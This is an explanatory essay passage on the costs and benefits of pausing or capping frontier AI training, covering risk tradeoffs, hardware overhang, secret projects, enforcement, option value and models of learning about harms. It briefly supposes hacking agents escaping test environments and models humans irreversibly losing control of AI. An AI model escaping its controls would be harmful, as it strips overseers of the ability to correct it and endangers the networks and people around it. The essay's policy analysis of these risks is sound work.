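Each side is unlikely to accept the other's probabilities. They can still answer Sunstein's two questions, about the worst case and what would be lost by avoiding it, if they are discussing the same policy. A moratorium on superintelligence would leave existing systems in use, so its supporters need not justify giving up everything AI can do. Its opponents can count as losses only the benefits that require superintelligence or would arrive later without it.

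## What harms can restrictions on AI cause, and how are they weighed?

Sunstein recommends comparing the losses on both sides, which requires a list of everything a restriction would do, including the harm it would cause. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, sets out a method for making such a list, called risk tradeoff analysis. Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and Wiener is a law professor at Duke University. They start with the target risk, the one a restriction is supposed to reduce, and then look for countervailing harms, which the restriction causes or makes more likely.

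Airbags are a simple case of a safety measure that also causes harm. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites official American figures from 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both types saved more people than they killed, but passenger-side airbags saved only about five for each child killed.

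Graham and Wiener sort countervailing harms by whether they are the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. The safety examples in this table come from Wiener and from Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002).

| Type | Kind of harm | People affected | Safety example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | After a ban on the sweetener cyclamate, people turned to saccharin, another suspected carcinogen | Developers stockpile chips during a pause, then quickly train a much more dangerous model |
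| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A flame retardant in children's pyjamas protected them from fire but raised their cancer risk | A hospital without access to stronger AI stays exposed to ordinary hackers |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Removing asbestos protects a building's users but endangers the workers who remove it | A company moves tests of hacking agents abroad, where an escape would hit foreign networks |
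| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A police chase stops a criminal but kills a bystander | A government uses powers meant for AI inspections to harass researchers |

Graham and Wiener weigh harms by comparing their probability, severity, timing and distribution, the number of people exposed, and the certainty of the estimates. Wiener argues that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable on its own. A patient may reasonably accept very dangerous surgery for a brain tumour, but might refuse a headache cure that causes even mild nausea.

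A harm caused by a restriction is not always a reason to drop the restriction. *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) points out that the harm may be small compared with the reduction in the target risk, or may be a reason to choose a better-designed restriction. In one American case, opponents of stricter limits on ground-level ozone argued that ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. A court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider this argument. After doing so, the agency proposed to keep its limits because it judged the extra harm negligible compared with the health benefits. Critics said that it had given their evidence too little weight.

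Nobody knows how often restrictions backfire. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple (1985) thought that many safety measures, and perhaps most, worked without noticeably shifting risk elsewhere.

### An international cap on training

The method is easier to judge when applied to a specific proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

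This is a severe limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale, potentially for decades. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme as a "Compute Pause Button".

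Opponents would say that such a cap delays cures, may never end and lets less careful developers take the lead. It could also cause unused hardware to accumulate, push developers to work in secret, weaken defences against other dangers and concentrate a dangerous amount of power in whoever enforces it.

### Hardware overhang

Companies would still buy chips during a cap on training compute, since they need them to run existing models. If governments lifted the cap all at once, a developer could use the accumulated chips to train a far larger model than any before. People who study AI call this unused training capacity a hardware overhang.

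According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the computing power used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, it would grow about 90 times in three years. Without a cap, researchers would probably see several models of intermediate size during that period, and might notice a problem in one before it became unmanageable. After a three-year cap, they might skip straight to the largest. The jump would probably be smaller than 90 times, however, because companies would order fewer chips if they could not use them for training.

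One argument against slowing AI is that fast progress now makes later progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more for safety than the amount of time available. Grace (2022) lists this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* among the reasons people had given her for not slowing AI, but she still thinks slowing it deserves serious consideration.

The size of the jump also depends on whether researchers keep finding better algorithms during the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered if regulators had limited the size of their training runs. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, developers would have better methods as well as more chips when a cap ended.

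*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one illustrative forecast, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the assumption is right, a cap on computing power prevents some progress altogether, which leaves less to arrive once the cap is lifted. The evidence from known techniques is more direct, but it is easier to discover a technique in a small experiment than to know that it will work in a huge one.

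The overhang that builds up under a cap is reversible, since governments can raise the cap in steps. The permanent loss would be a catastrophe that followed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so the risk of such a jump counts against the cap's safety benefit. No government has yet imposed and lifted such a cap, so the evidence consists of trends and models.

Scher and colleagues could have avoided most of the problem by proposing to decommission the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and factories it needed. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI, although this means less warning if a country breaks the agreement.

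### Secret development

A cap also gives governments and companies a reason to hide their work. The leading American companies now publish some safety tests, and several have promised to admit outside evaluators. A secret project would do neither, so outsiders might learn about its problems only after a serious accident.

Very large training runs are hard to hide at the moment because they take thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist. But they cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. A developer could then train something as capable as the strongest permitted model without telling the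 inspectors. One big discovery could bring that date closer. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between a leader in AI and a follower, either of which can make secret advances. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast, but it is a concern for an agreement that may need to last decades. Tight limits on chip production would presumably give the countries longer.

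Governments sometimes cheat on agreements to restrict dangerous technologies. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme. This shows that a ban can fail, but not that the world would have been safer without one. For AI, the relevant comparison is between fewer, hidden projects under a ban and more, open projects without one. Inspectors could shut down a hidden project, but its scientists would keep the knowledge they had gained.

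### Defensive uses

People can use AI to find weaknesses in software or help design vaccines. Since the agreement would leave existing models available, it would prevent only defences that need stronger models. It would also keep those stronger models from attackers, at least if everyone complied. The loss would therefore be greatest for dangers that do not depend on advanced AI, such as natural pandemics. Grace mentions the argument that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks enough to lower the total risk.

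Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences could replace a cap. They think some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will be cheap and extremely hard to stop. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get the AI they need before all the important computer systems are secure. That is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but it does not make the defences lost under a cap worthless.

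Engineers could build most of these defences after a cap ended, but any deaths in the meantime would be permanent. Medicine provides some evidence that safety rules can delay protective technology for a long time. Grace says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people worldwide every year. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, because the trials might have failed. The effects of an AI model that was never trained are even harder to estimate.

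### Enforcement power

Under the proposed agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would track chips and interview researchers. If sanctions failed to stop a prohibited project, governments could take other steps to disrupt it. An executive council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the system.

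Scher and colleagues admit that parts of the agreement they propose "could be misused for authoritarian abuse". They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument works only if someone can control a superintelligence, and they think developers are not on track to be able to.

Scher and colleagues note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents are somewhat reassuring, since the country has held elections throughout. However, far more businesses depend on computing than on enriched uranium. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors might eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and say it would not be morally desirable.

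Graham and Wiener were themselves wary of central power and warned against a "physician king", a single agency that would resolve every tradeoff by choosing the best strategy. Esty (1996), in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of their book, thought them too cautious and preferred a small group of experts with authority across government departments. An international council that controlled all large-scale training would hold much more power than such a group. Grace argues that coordination need not be so centralised, since researchers, funders and journals can restrain a technology through their own decisions. For example, countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Such informal restraint involves less power, but it would probably not stop a determined government.

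A legislature can repeal inspection powers unless a government has already used them to entrench itself, in which case the loss of political freedom might be permanent. There is little evidence about how likely this would be under an AI agreement.

Better technology could make enforcement less intrusive. Scher and colleagues suggest tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would show whether someone was training a new model or only running an existing one. This would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. Wiener calls an option "risk-superior" if it reduces both the target risk and the countervailing harm. His example is the surgeon Joseph Lister's work on antiseptics. At one hospital Lister studied, the death rate from infection after amputations fell from 45 to 15 per cent, so surgeons could amputate to save patients from gangrene with much less risk of killing them.

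### Side benefits of slower AI

Rascoff and Revesz complain that risk tradeoff analysis counts the harmful side effects of regulation and ignores the helpful ones. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust reduced air pollution, as intended, but also prevented many deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looks only for harmful side effects will miss such benefits and so be biased against regulation. Rascoff and Revesz argue that White House reviewers and the courts make this bias worse by paying more attention to harmful side effects than to helpful ones.

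Wiener's more recent work largely meets this criticism. He and his colleagues now list "co-benefits" together with countervailing risks.

Slower AI development could have side benefits besides reducing the risk it targets. Scher and colleagues mention less mass unemployment, less misuse and a lower risk of geopolitical instability. Workers would also have longer to retrain, and electricity companies would have longer to prepare for new data centres. People who do not expect a catastrophe might favour a slowdown for these reasons. But each benefit needs the same scrutiny as the harms. Slower automation protects some people's jobs but delays cheaper goods for others. If the target risk already includes every serious misuse of AI, counting less misuse as a side benefit would count it twice.

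People can easily apply different standards of evidence to the risks of AI and the risks of restricting it. Wiener quotes the policy scholar Howard Margolis, who says regulators often assume the worst about the risk a rule targets but accept a risk the rule creates only when the evidence is beyond dispute. In the AI debate, the bias can go either way. Someone who demands proof that AI could cause extinction may accept a speculative argument about overhang, while someone alarmed by extinction may dismiss overhang for lack of proof.

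### A certain loss against an uncertain catastrophe

Even a complete and unbiased list would not be enough to decide whether to adopt the cap. Some items are easy to combine because they concern the same outcome. Suppose the cap would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, but overhang and secret projects would each add one percentage point. The chance would then be 7 per cent, a net reduction of three points, although these estimates might be badly wrong.

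There is no similar way to compare the three-point reduction with intrusive inspections or the loss of useful AI. Wiener says the best choice depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and the "evaluative weights" people give them, but the method does not supply those weights. In medicine, the patient can often provide them and will live with the result. A government that adopts a cap decides for millions of people who disagree about the weights, and for others who are not yet born.

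Suppose a government is certain that a cap will cause a modest loss, and it scores that loss as 1 and extinction as 1,000. Judged by expected value, the cap is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. But reasonable estimates of the reduction might range from 0.01 to 3 points, which would put the benefit anywhere from 0.1 to 30. Estimates for ordinary regulations can span a wide range too (Sunstein 2014). If the government scored extinction as a million instead, the cap would easily be worthwhile even at the lowest estimate. As with Farber's formula, the answer would then depend mostly on how bad the government judged extinction to be.

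Critics have raised a similar objection over solar radiation modification, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. McLaren's *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* argues that risk-risk analysis would probably encourage people to rely too much on the technology, and calls for a "genuinely precautionary" approach that concentrates on avoiding the worst outcomes. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener's *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* defends the method as a way to compare how different policies reduce, increase or shift risks.

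McLaren's approach would settle the matter if a cap could cause only modest harms, such as inconvenience and expense. It is less decisive if a cap could itself lead to a catastrophe through a sudden jump or a secret project. People who want above all to avoid the worst outcome would still have to estimate whether the cap made it less likely.

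## What is it worth to keep a choice open when either path may close it?

Some of the estimates governments would need before adopting a cap may improve with time. Researchers could learn within a few years whether they can control far more capable AI systems, but only a government that had not yet committed could make full use of what they learned. Economists put a value on this freedom to decide later. Sunstein gives the example of land with gold under it. Mining may cost too much today, but the owner can start if the cost falls, so the right to mine is worth something even if nobody ever uses it.

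*Option value, an introductory guide*, a post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, describes how people in the movement have applied the same idea to existential risk and even to career choice. In the AI debate, option value is the reason for giving extra weight to waiting. The original theory supports this, but it assumes that people can reverse a decision to wait and cannot reverse a decision to act. If either decision could be irreversible, option value may favour either side.

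### The two-period model

Arrow and Fisher developed the theory for decisions about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest version.

A government must decide in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. If it preserves the land now, it can still develop it later, but it cannot undo development. It does not know how the benefits of preservation and development in the second period will compare until that period starts.

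Write B₁ for the benefit in the first period and B₂ for the benefit in the second, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. The letter θ stands for whatever the government does not yet know, and E for an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Developing the land now is worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Preserving it now is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

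because the government will learn θ and then choose whichever use of the land is better. Now suppose an analyst overlooks the learning and plans both periods in advance, using averages. To this analyst, preserving the land seems to be worth only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Option value is the difference between the last two expressions. It can't be negative, because a government that learns θ can ignore it. It is positive whenever learning θ might change the government's decision.

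The error from relying on averages always favours developing the land. Averages give the right value for development, since new information is no use to a government that can no longer change its decision, but they understate the value of preserving the land, which leaves the choice open. Henry proved that planners who rely on averages therefore make irreversible decisions too often.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) considers a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing. Its average profit is 1, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But an owner who waits one period will find out what the project pays and go ahead only if it pays 4. That gives a profit of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, which the owner has to discount because it arrives later. If a gain next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today, waiting is worth 1.35, so the owner should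 wait even though going ahead now would make an average profit of 1. If a later gain is worth only 50 per cent as much, waiting is worth 0.75 and the owner should go ahead at once. The two choices are equally good when a later gain is worth two-thirds of the same gain today.

Traeger separates what the owner gains by learning from what the owner would have without it. At 90 per cent, 0.9 of the 1.35 comes from being able to do the project later, and the other 0.45 comes from learning. Only the 0.45 is what Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value". At 50 per cent, the quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.25, although waiting would be a mistake. So someone who favours a pause can be right that waiting has quasi-option value but wrong to conclude that developers should wait.

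In a 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm that can build a factory now or later with an investor who holds a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. Their measure of option value is how much the firm gains from being able to postpone, compared with having to decide now or never. In Traeger's example this value is 0.35 at 90 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. Fisher argued that this measure was equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's, but Traeger shows that the two can differ. Dixit and Pindyck's measure shows directly whether postponing is worthwhile, and Arrow and Fisher's shows how much of the benefit comes from learning.

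On either measure, the value of flexibility and the value of learning depend on each other. Fisher explains that postponing a project has value only if the decision-maker will learn something by waiting, and that what they learn has value only if they can still postpone it. The OECD likewise says that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual cost-benefit rule only if there is also a chance to learn more.

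In the simple case for slowing AI, building a dangerous system is like developing wild land, and holding back is like preserving it. If waiting is reversible and informative, people who favour caution are right to give waiting extra weight. The symmetry objection is that waiting is not reversible.

### When restrictions are hard to reverse too

Climate economists faced the same objection in the 1990s. Several had used the 1974 papers to argue for stronger early cuts in emissions, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and emitting them seemed comparable to developing wild land. But cutting emissions can also be hard to reverse.

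Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility, the permanent damage from pollution and the sunk costs of controlling it, which "work in opposite directions". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks both, so a policy based on it may come too early or too late.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the tension between irreversible pollution and irreversible spending on pollution control. Pindyck reports that in Kolstad's work, the original result holds when pollution control has no sunk costs, so faster learning means lower emissions now. When at least part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty may raise or lower today's emissions.

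Even without sunk costs, the 1974 result doesn't always hold. That result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, is that people who expect to learn more should do less now of whatever they can't undo. In 1980 Larry Epstein showed that the early papers had relied on special cases, and he worked out one set of conditions under which the effect must hold and another under which its opposite must. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set. They derived another condition under which the effect does hold.

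In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing climate model. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected better information should cut emissions by less today than one that expected none. A government that will soon know how bad warming is has less reason to make expensive cuts before then, provided it can still make deep cuts later.

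*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, including whenever information becomes more valuable as people keep more flexibility. However, the effect fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one time to another.

Pindyck's own models can strongly favour delaying a restriction. In one example, a country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and its government can permanently end the emissions for $2 billion. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, but that figure varies randomly, typically by about 20 per cent a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the government should act now, because the damage is above the threshold of $16 a ton. Once Pindyck allows for the uncertainty, the threshold rises to $32, so the government should wait. Acting now would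 bring a net benefit of about $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. If the damage figure were twice as volatile, the threshold would be almost $60.

Permanent damage, by contrast, favours acting earlier. In another of Pindyck's examples, it is uncertain how much of the pollutant will accumulate. If 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year, the government should act when there are about 13 million tons in the environment. If none ever disappears, it should act at less than 7 million tons.

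More uncertainty still means more delay in that second case, even though the damage is completely irreversible. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy permanently commits a country to the cost of lower emissions, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution. He admits that assuming the whole cost of a policy is sunk may be extreme.

Supporters of an AI pause can reasonably question both halves of that explanation. A pause that officials can lift next month isn't a permanent commitment, and allowing a training run that could end in catastrophe is very different from allowing another month of ordinary pollution. But a treaty that is hard to repeal looks much more like Pindyck's policy, so his result would count against adopting it early.

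Some climate models do include a catastrophe. Narain and Fisher assume that a country can't recover what it invests in cutting emissions, that some greenhouse gases never break down, and that a catastrophe becomes more likely as the gases build up. The country can therefore reduce the danger by investing in cuts. This resembles the AI argument, since advocates of a pause also want to lower the chance of a disaster. Pindyck, however, thinks this kind of uncertainty has a very limited effect and works much like a higher discount rate, which gives later outcomes less weight.

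*Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) also includes both kinds of irreversibility. As long as there is some chance that warming is irreversible, acting early has an option value, but irreversible investment weakens the case for acting early. None of this literature gives a general rule for a government that could regret either choice, so the government has to look at the numbers in its own case.

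### An invented example

Suppose a developer can build a new AI system now or wait. All the numbers here are invented, in units of benefit to the world as a whole. The system is safe with probability 0.9, in which case building it now is worth 100. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous, and building it is worth −500. On average, building now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Never building the system is worth 0. A safe system built later is worth 80, 20 less than one built now, because people go without the benefits while they wait.

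Suppose first that waiting is sure to reveal whether the system is safe. The developer then builds the system only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. This is much better than the 40 from building now, even though building now looked like a good bet.

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same risk later for a smaller benefit. Building is then worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = 22. That is still better than never building, but worse than building immediately.

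Let q be the probability that waiting reveals the truth. The average value of waiting is

72q + 22(1 − q) = 22 + 50q,

which exceeds 40 when q is above 0.36. Here 50 is what the information is worth, since it would let the developer avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 500. The delay costs 18 on average, because the loss of 20 matters only if the system is safe. Waiting is worthwhile when 50q is greater than 18.

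So far the developer can end the wait at will, as in the 1974 model. Now suppose that the pause becomes stuck with probability s, whether or not the system is safe, and that a stuck pause is worth 0. Waiting then beats building now only if

(1 − s)(22 + 50q) > 40.

| Chance that waiting reveals the truth (q) | Value of waiting if the pause never sticks | Waiting is better if the chance of a stuck pause (s) is below |
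|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 59.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 0.15 |
| 0.36 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 34.5 | Never better |

If waiting is certain to reveal the truth, a pause with a 40 per cent chance of never ending is worth accepting. If waiting has only a 50 per cent chance of revealing the truth, even a 20 per cent chance of the pause never ending is too high. An optimist about research and a pessimist about politics could therefore agree on every other number here and still disagree about whether to pause.

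If s were 1, waiting would be just as irreversible as building. No later choice would remain for new information to improve, so option value would vanish, leaving only the averages of 40 for building and 0 for waiting. The symmetry objection would then be completely right about irreversibility. It is less convincing if s is 0.05, because waiting would preserve a later choice 95 per cent of the time, while building never would.

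The other numbers matter as well. If the chance of disaster were 2 per cent instead of 10, building now would be worth 88, while waiting would be worth 78.4 even if it were certain to reveal the truth and the pause could never stick. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent but the disaster were worth −1,000, building now would be worth −10. That is worse than not building at all, and waiting would be better for any q above 0 and any s below 1. In both cases the disagreement is really about how likely or how bad the disaster is.

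The symmetry objection is right that the theory of option value doesn't by itself favour slowing down or continuing, but the two kinds of irreversibility need not cancel out. Which path the theory favours depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, how much would be lost by delay, how much people would learn and how likely they are to get stuck. People can use evidence to argue about each of these without exact figures. For example, someone who accepted the other numbers, thought q was at least 0.5 and was confident that s was below 0.1 would know enough to choose the pause.

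### What the example leaves out

In the example, the developer can learn by waiting but cannot make the system safer. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, observes that delay can be worthwhile either because people will decide better later or because the action will become more beneficial. Amodei and others want time partly for the second reason. Suppose safety research during the wait halves the chance of disaster, from 10 to 5 per cent, and reveals nothing else. Building later is then worth 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 500 = 51, so waiting is better even without learning. The same holds whenever research reduces the chance of disaster below about 6.9 per cent.

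The same post warns that delay sometimes means missing an important window of opportunity, as well as gradually losing benefits. A fixed loss of 20 doesn't capture that, because the loss could jump if, for instance, a short delay ruined the chance of an international agreement.

The developer in the example also waits only once. Suppose one period of waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth, and a second, at a further cost of 20, would reveal it for certain. A developer who can wait only once gets 47 on average, while one who can extend the wait if the first period reveals nothing gets 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 54 = 63. This favours pauses with review dates, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, over pauses of a fixed length. But each extension may also make a pause harder to end, which would raise s with every review.

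The example also assumes that a developer who builds can do nothing afterwards to limit a disaster. Some harms would emerge gradually, and a developer might notice them and withdraw the system. If withdrawal limited the damage to 50 instead of 500, building now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is more than waiting could be worth even with perfect information. Building would then be a good way to learn. Much of the disagreement about releasing today's models is probably about whether they could be withdrawn in time.

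Finally, the example leaves out rival developers. Suppose waiting would reveal the truth for certain and the pause could not become permanent, but a less careful developer might build a similar system first. If that developer's system had a 20 per cent chance of causing the disaster, it would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20 to the world. Waiting would then beat building now only if the chance of being overtaken was below about 35 per cent. If the rival was as careful as the developer who waited, its system would be worth 40 to the world, the same as building now. The world would then lose nothing from the attempt to wait, although the developer who waited might lose a great deal.

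## Does waiting teach us what we need to know?

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. They can learn some things about AI by studying existing models. Other things may become clear only when somebody builds a stronger model or when millions of people use one, and a pause postpones those discoveries along with the danger. Two economic models lead to very different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn.

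### Learning over time and learning through use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which every industry uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some industries that switched can't switch back. For example, it may be impossible to get chatbots out of secondary schools even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

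Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. An industry should adopt the new technology only when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the industry is stuck with it after a disaster),

where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. As the uneventful years pass, μ falls and more industries should switch.

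In their illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries that adopt the technology cannot later give it up. By their formula, the probability of a disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one. Adoption should start slowly, speed up later and take about 40 years to complete. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6 per cent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it, but only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits.

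Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that companies adopt the technology too fast if they ignore part of the harm it does to others. One remedy they suggest is to keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

This is an argument for using AI slowly, not for pausing its development. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few industries use it, so slow adoption does not reduce dangers that arise during training. In the model, an uneventful year with weak AI is also just as reassuring as one with strong AI.

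Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, and this is the assumption that has drawn the most criticism. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. They also say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that early use might help people learn.

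Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a planner who chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so the planner learns nothing if nobody uses it. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", where researchers can discover the harm without any use.

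To see how much this matters, suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3 per period, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Where laboratory tests are possible, they detect a harmful technology half the time. The set-up is from Gans, but the numbers are invented. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period.

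| How the planner learns | Can people stop using AI later? | 30% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm | 40% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes or no | All | None | None |
| Through use | Yes | All | All | All |
| Through use | No | 59% | 46% | None |
| In the laboratory | Yes | All | None | None |
| In the laboratory | No | None | None | None |

With a 40 per cent chance of harm, using AI everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But if people can stop later, trying AI is worthwhile because it gives the planner a 60 per cent chance of discovering that AI is safe, which is worth 0.54. If people can't stop, optimistic planners use AI less widely than they would without learning, while slightly pessimistic planners use it more widely.

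Which kind of learning is realistic depends on the harm. Gans notes that regulators already test drugs and building materials before people use them. Tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

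But learning through use can be slow. An opinion piece in Business & Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley Jr., who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both were very useful, and governments banned them only after the lead had poisoned people and the chemicals in refrigerants had damaged the ozone layer.

Neither model fits extinction well. Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a planner would survive and could respond to. If the first clear sign of harm is a catastrophe that nobody survives, learning through use is worth nothing. So someone could reasonably accept Gans's argument about releasing today's chatbots and still want to wait before training a far more capable system.

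### What a month of pause is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models the risk of losing control of AI directly. Its model covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

The hazard is the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control, given that they haven't lost it yet. It has two sources. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, so it adds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, so it depends on how far developers advance and not on how long they take. Safety research reduces both:

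monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If the hazards of all the months add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Suppose a developer pauses briefly and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Each month of the pause reduces H by about

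mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard from the model already running.

At the start of the period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a one-month pause is worth about 0.117. It would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to roughly 72 per cent. A later pause is worth less, and from month 15.9 of the 18 it raises the probability, because the current model is by then already dangerous to run and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

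A pause is worth much more if the developer uses the computing power it frees for safety research. The figures above assume that safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of the developer's computing power. If it also gets the 50 per cent that normally goes to making models more capable, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. Safety research then has eleven times as much computing power but produces knowledge only 2.16 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. If all the computing power goes to customers instead, researchers learn at half the usual speed and a pause stops helping at month 14.8.

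All of these numbers are outputs of a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are judgements by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. The figure for the productivity of safety research also rests on the group's guess that a system of independent risk assessments and government limits would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that a month of research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard to produce the same reduction.

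The model therefore can't be used to find out whether a pause would teach researchers enough, since it starts from a judgement that extra time helps a great deal. It is more useful for working out what happens if that judgement is wrong. If safety research achieves nothing, using up a year of delay by limiting the computing power for capability research raises the modelled probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous AI models for longer.

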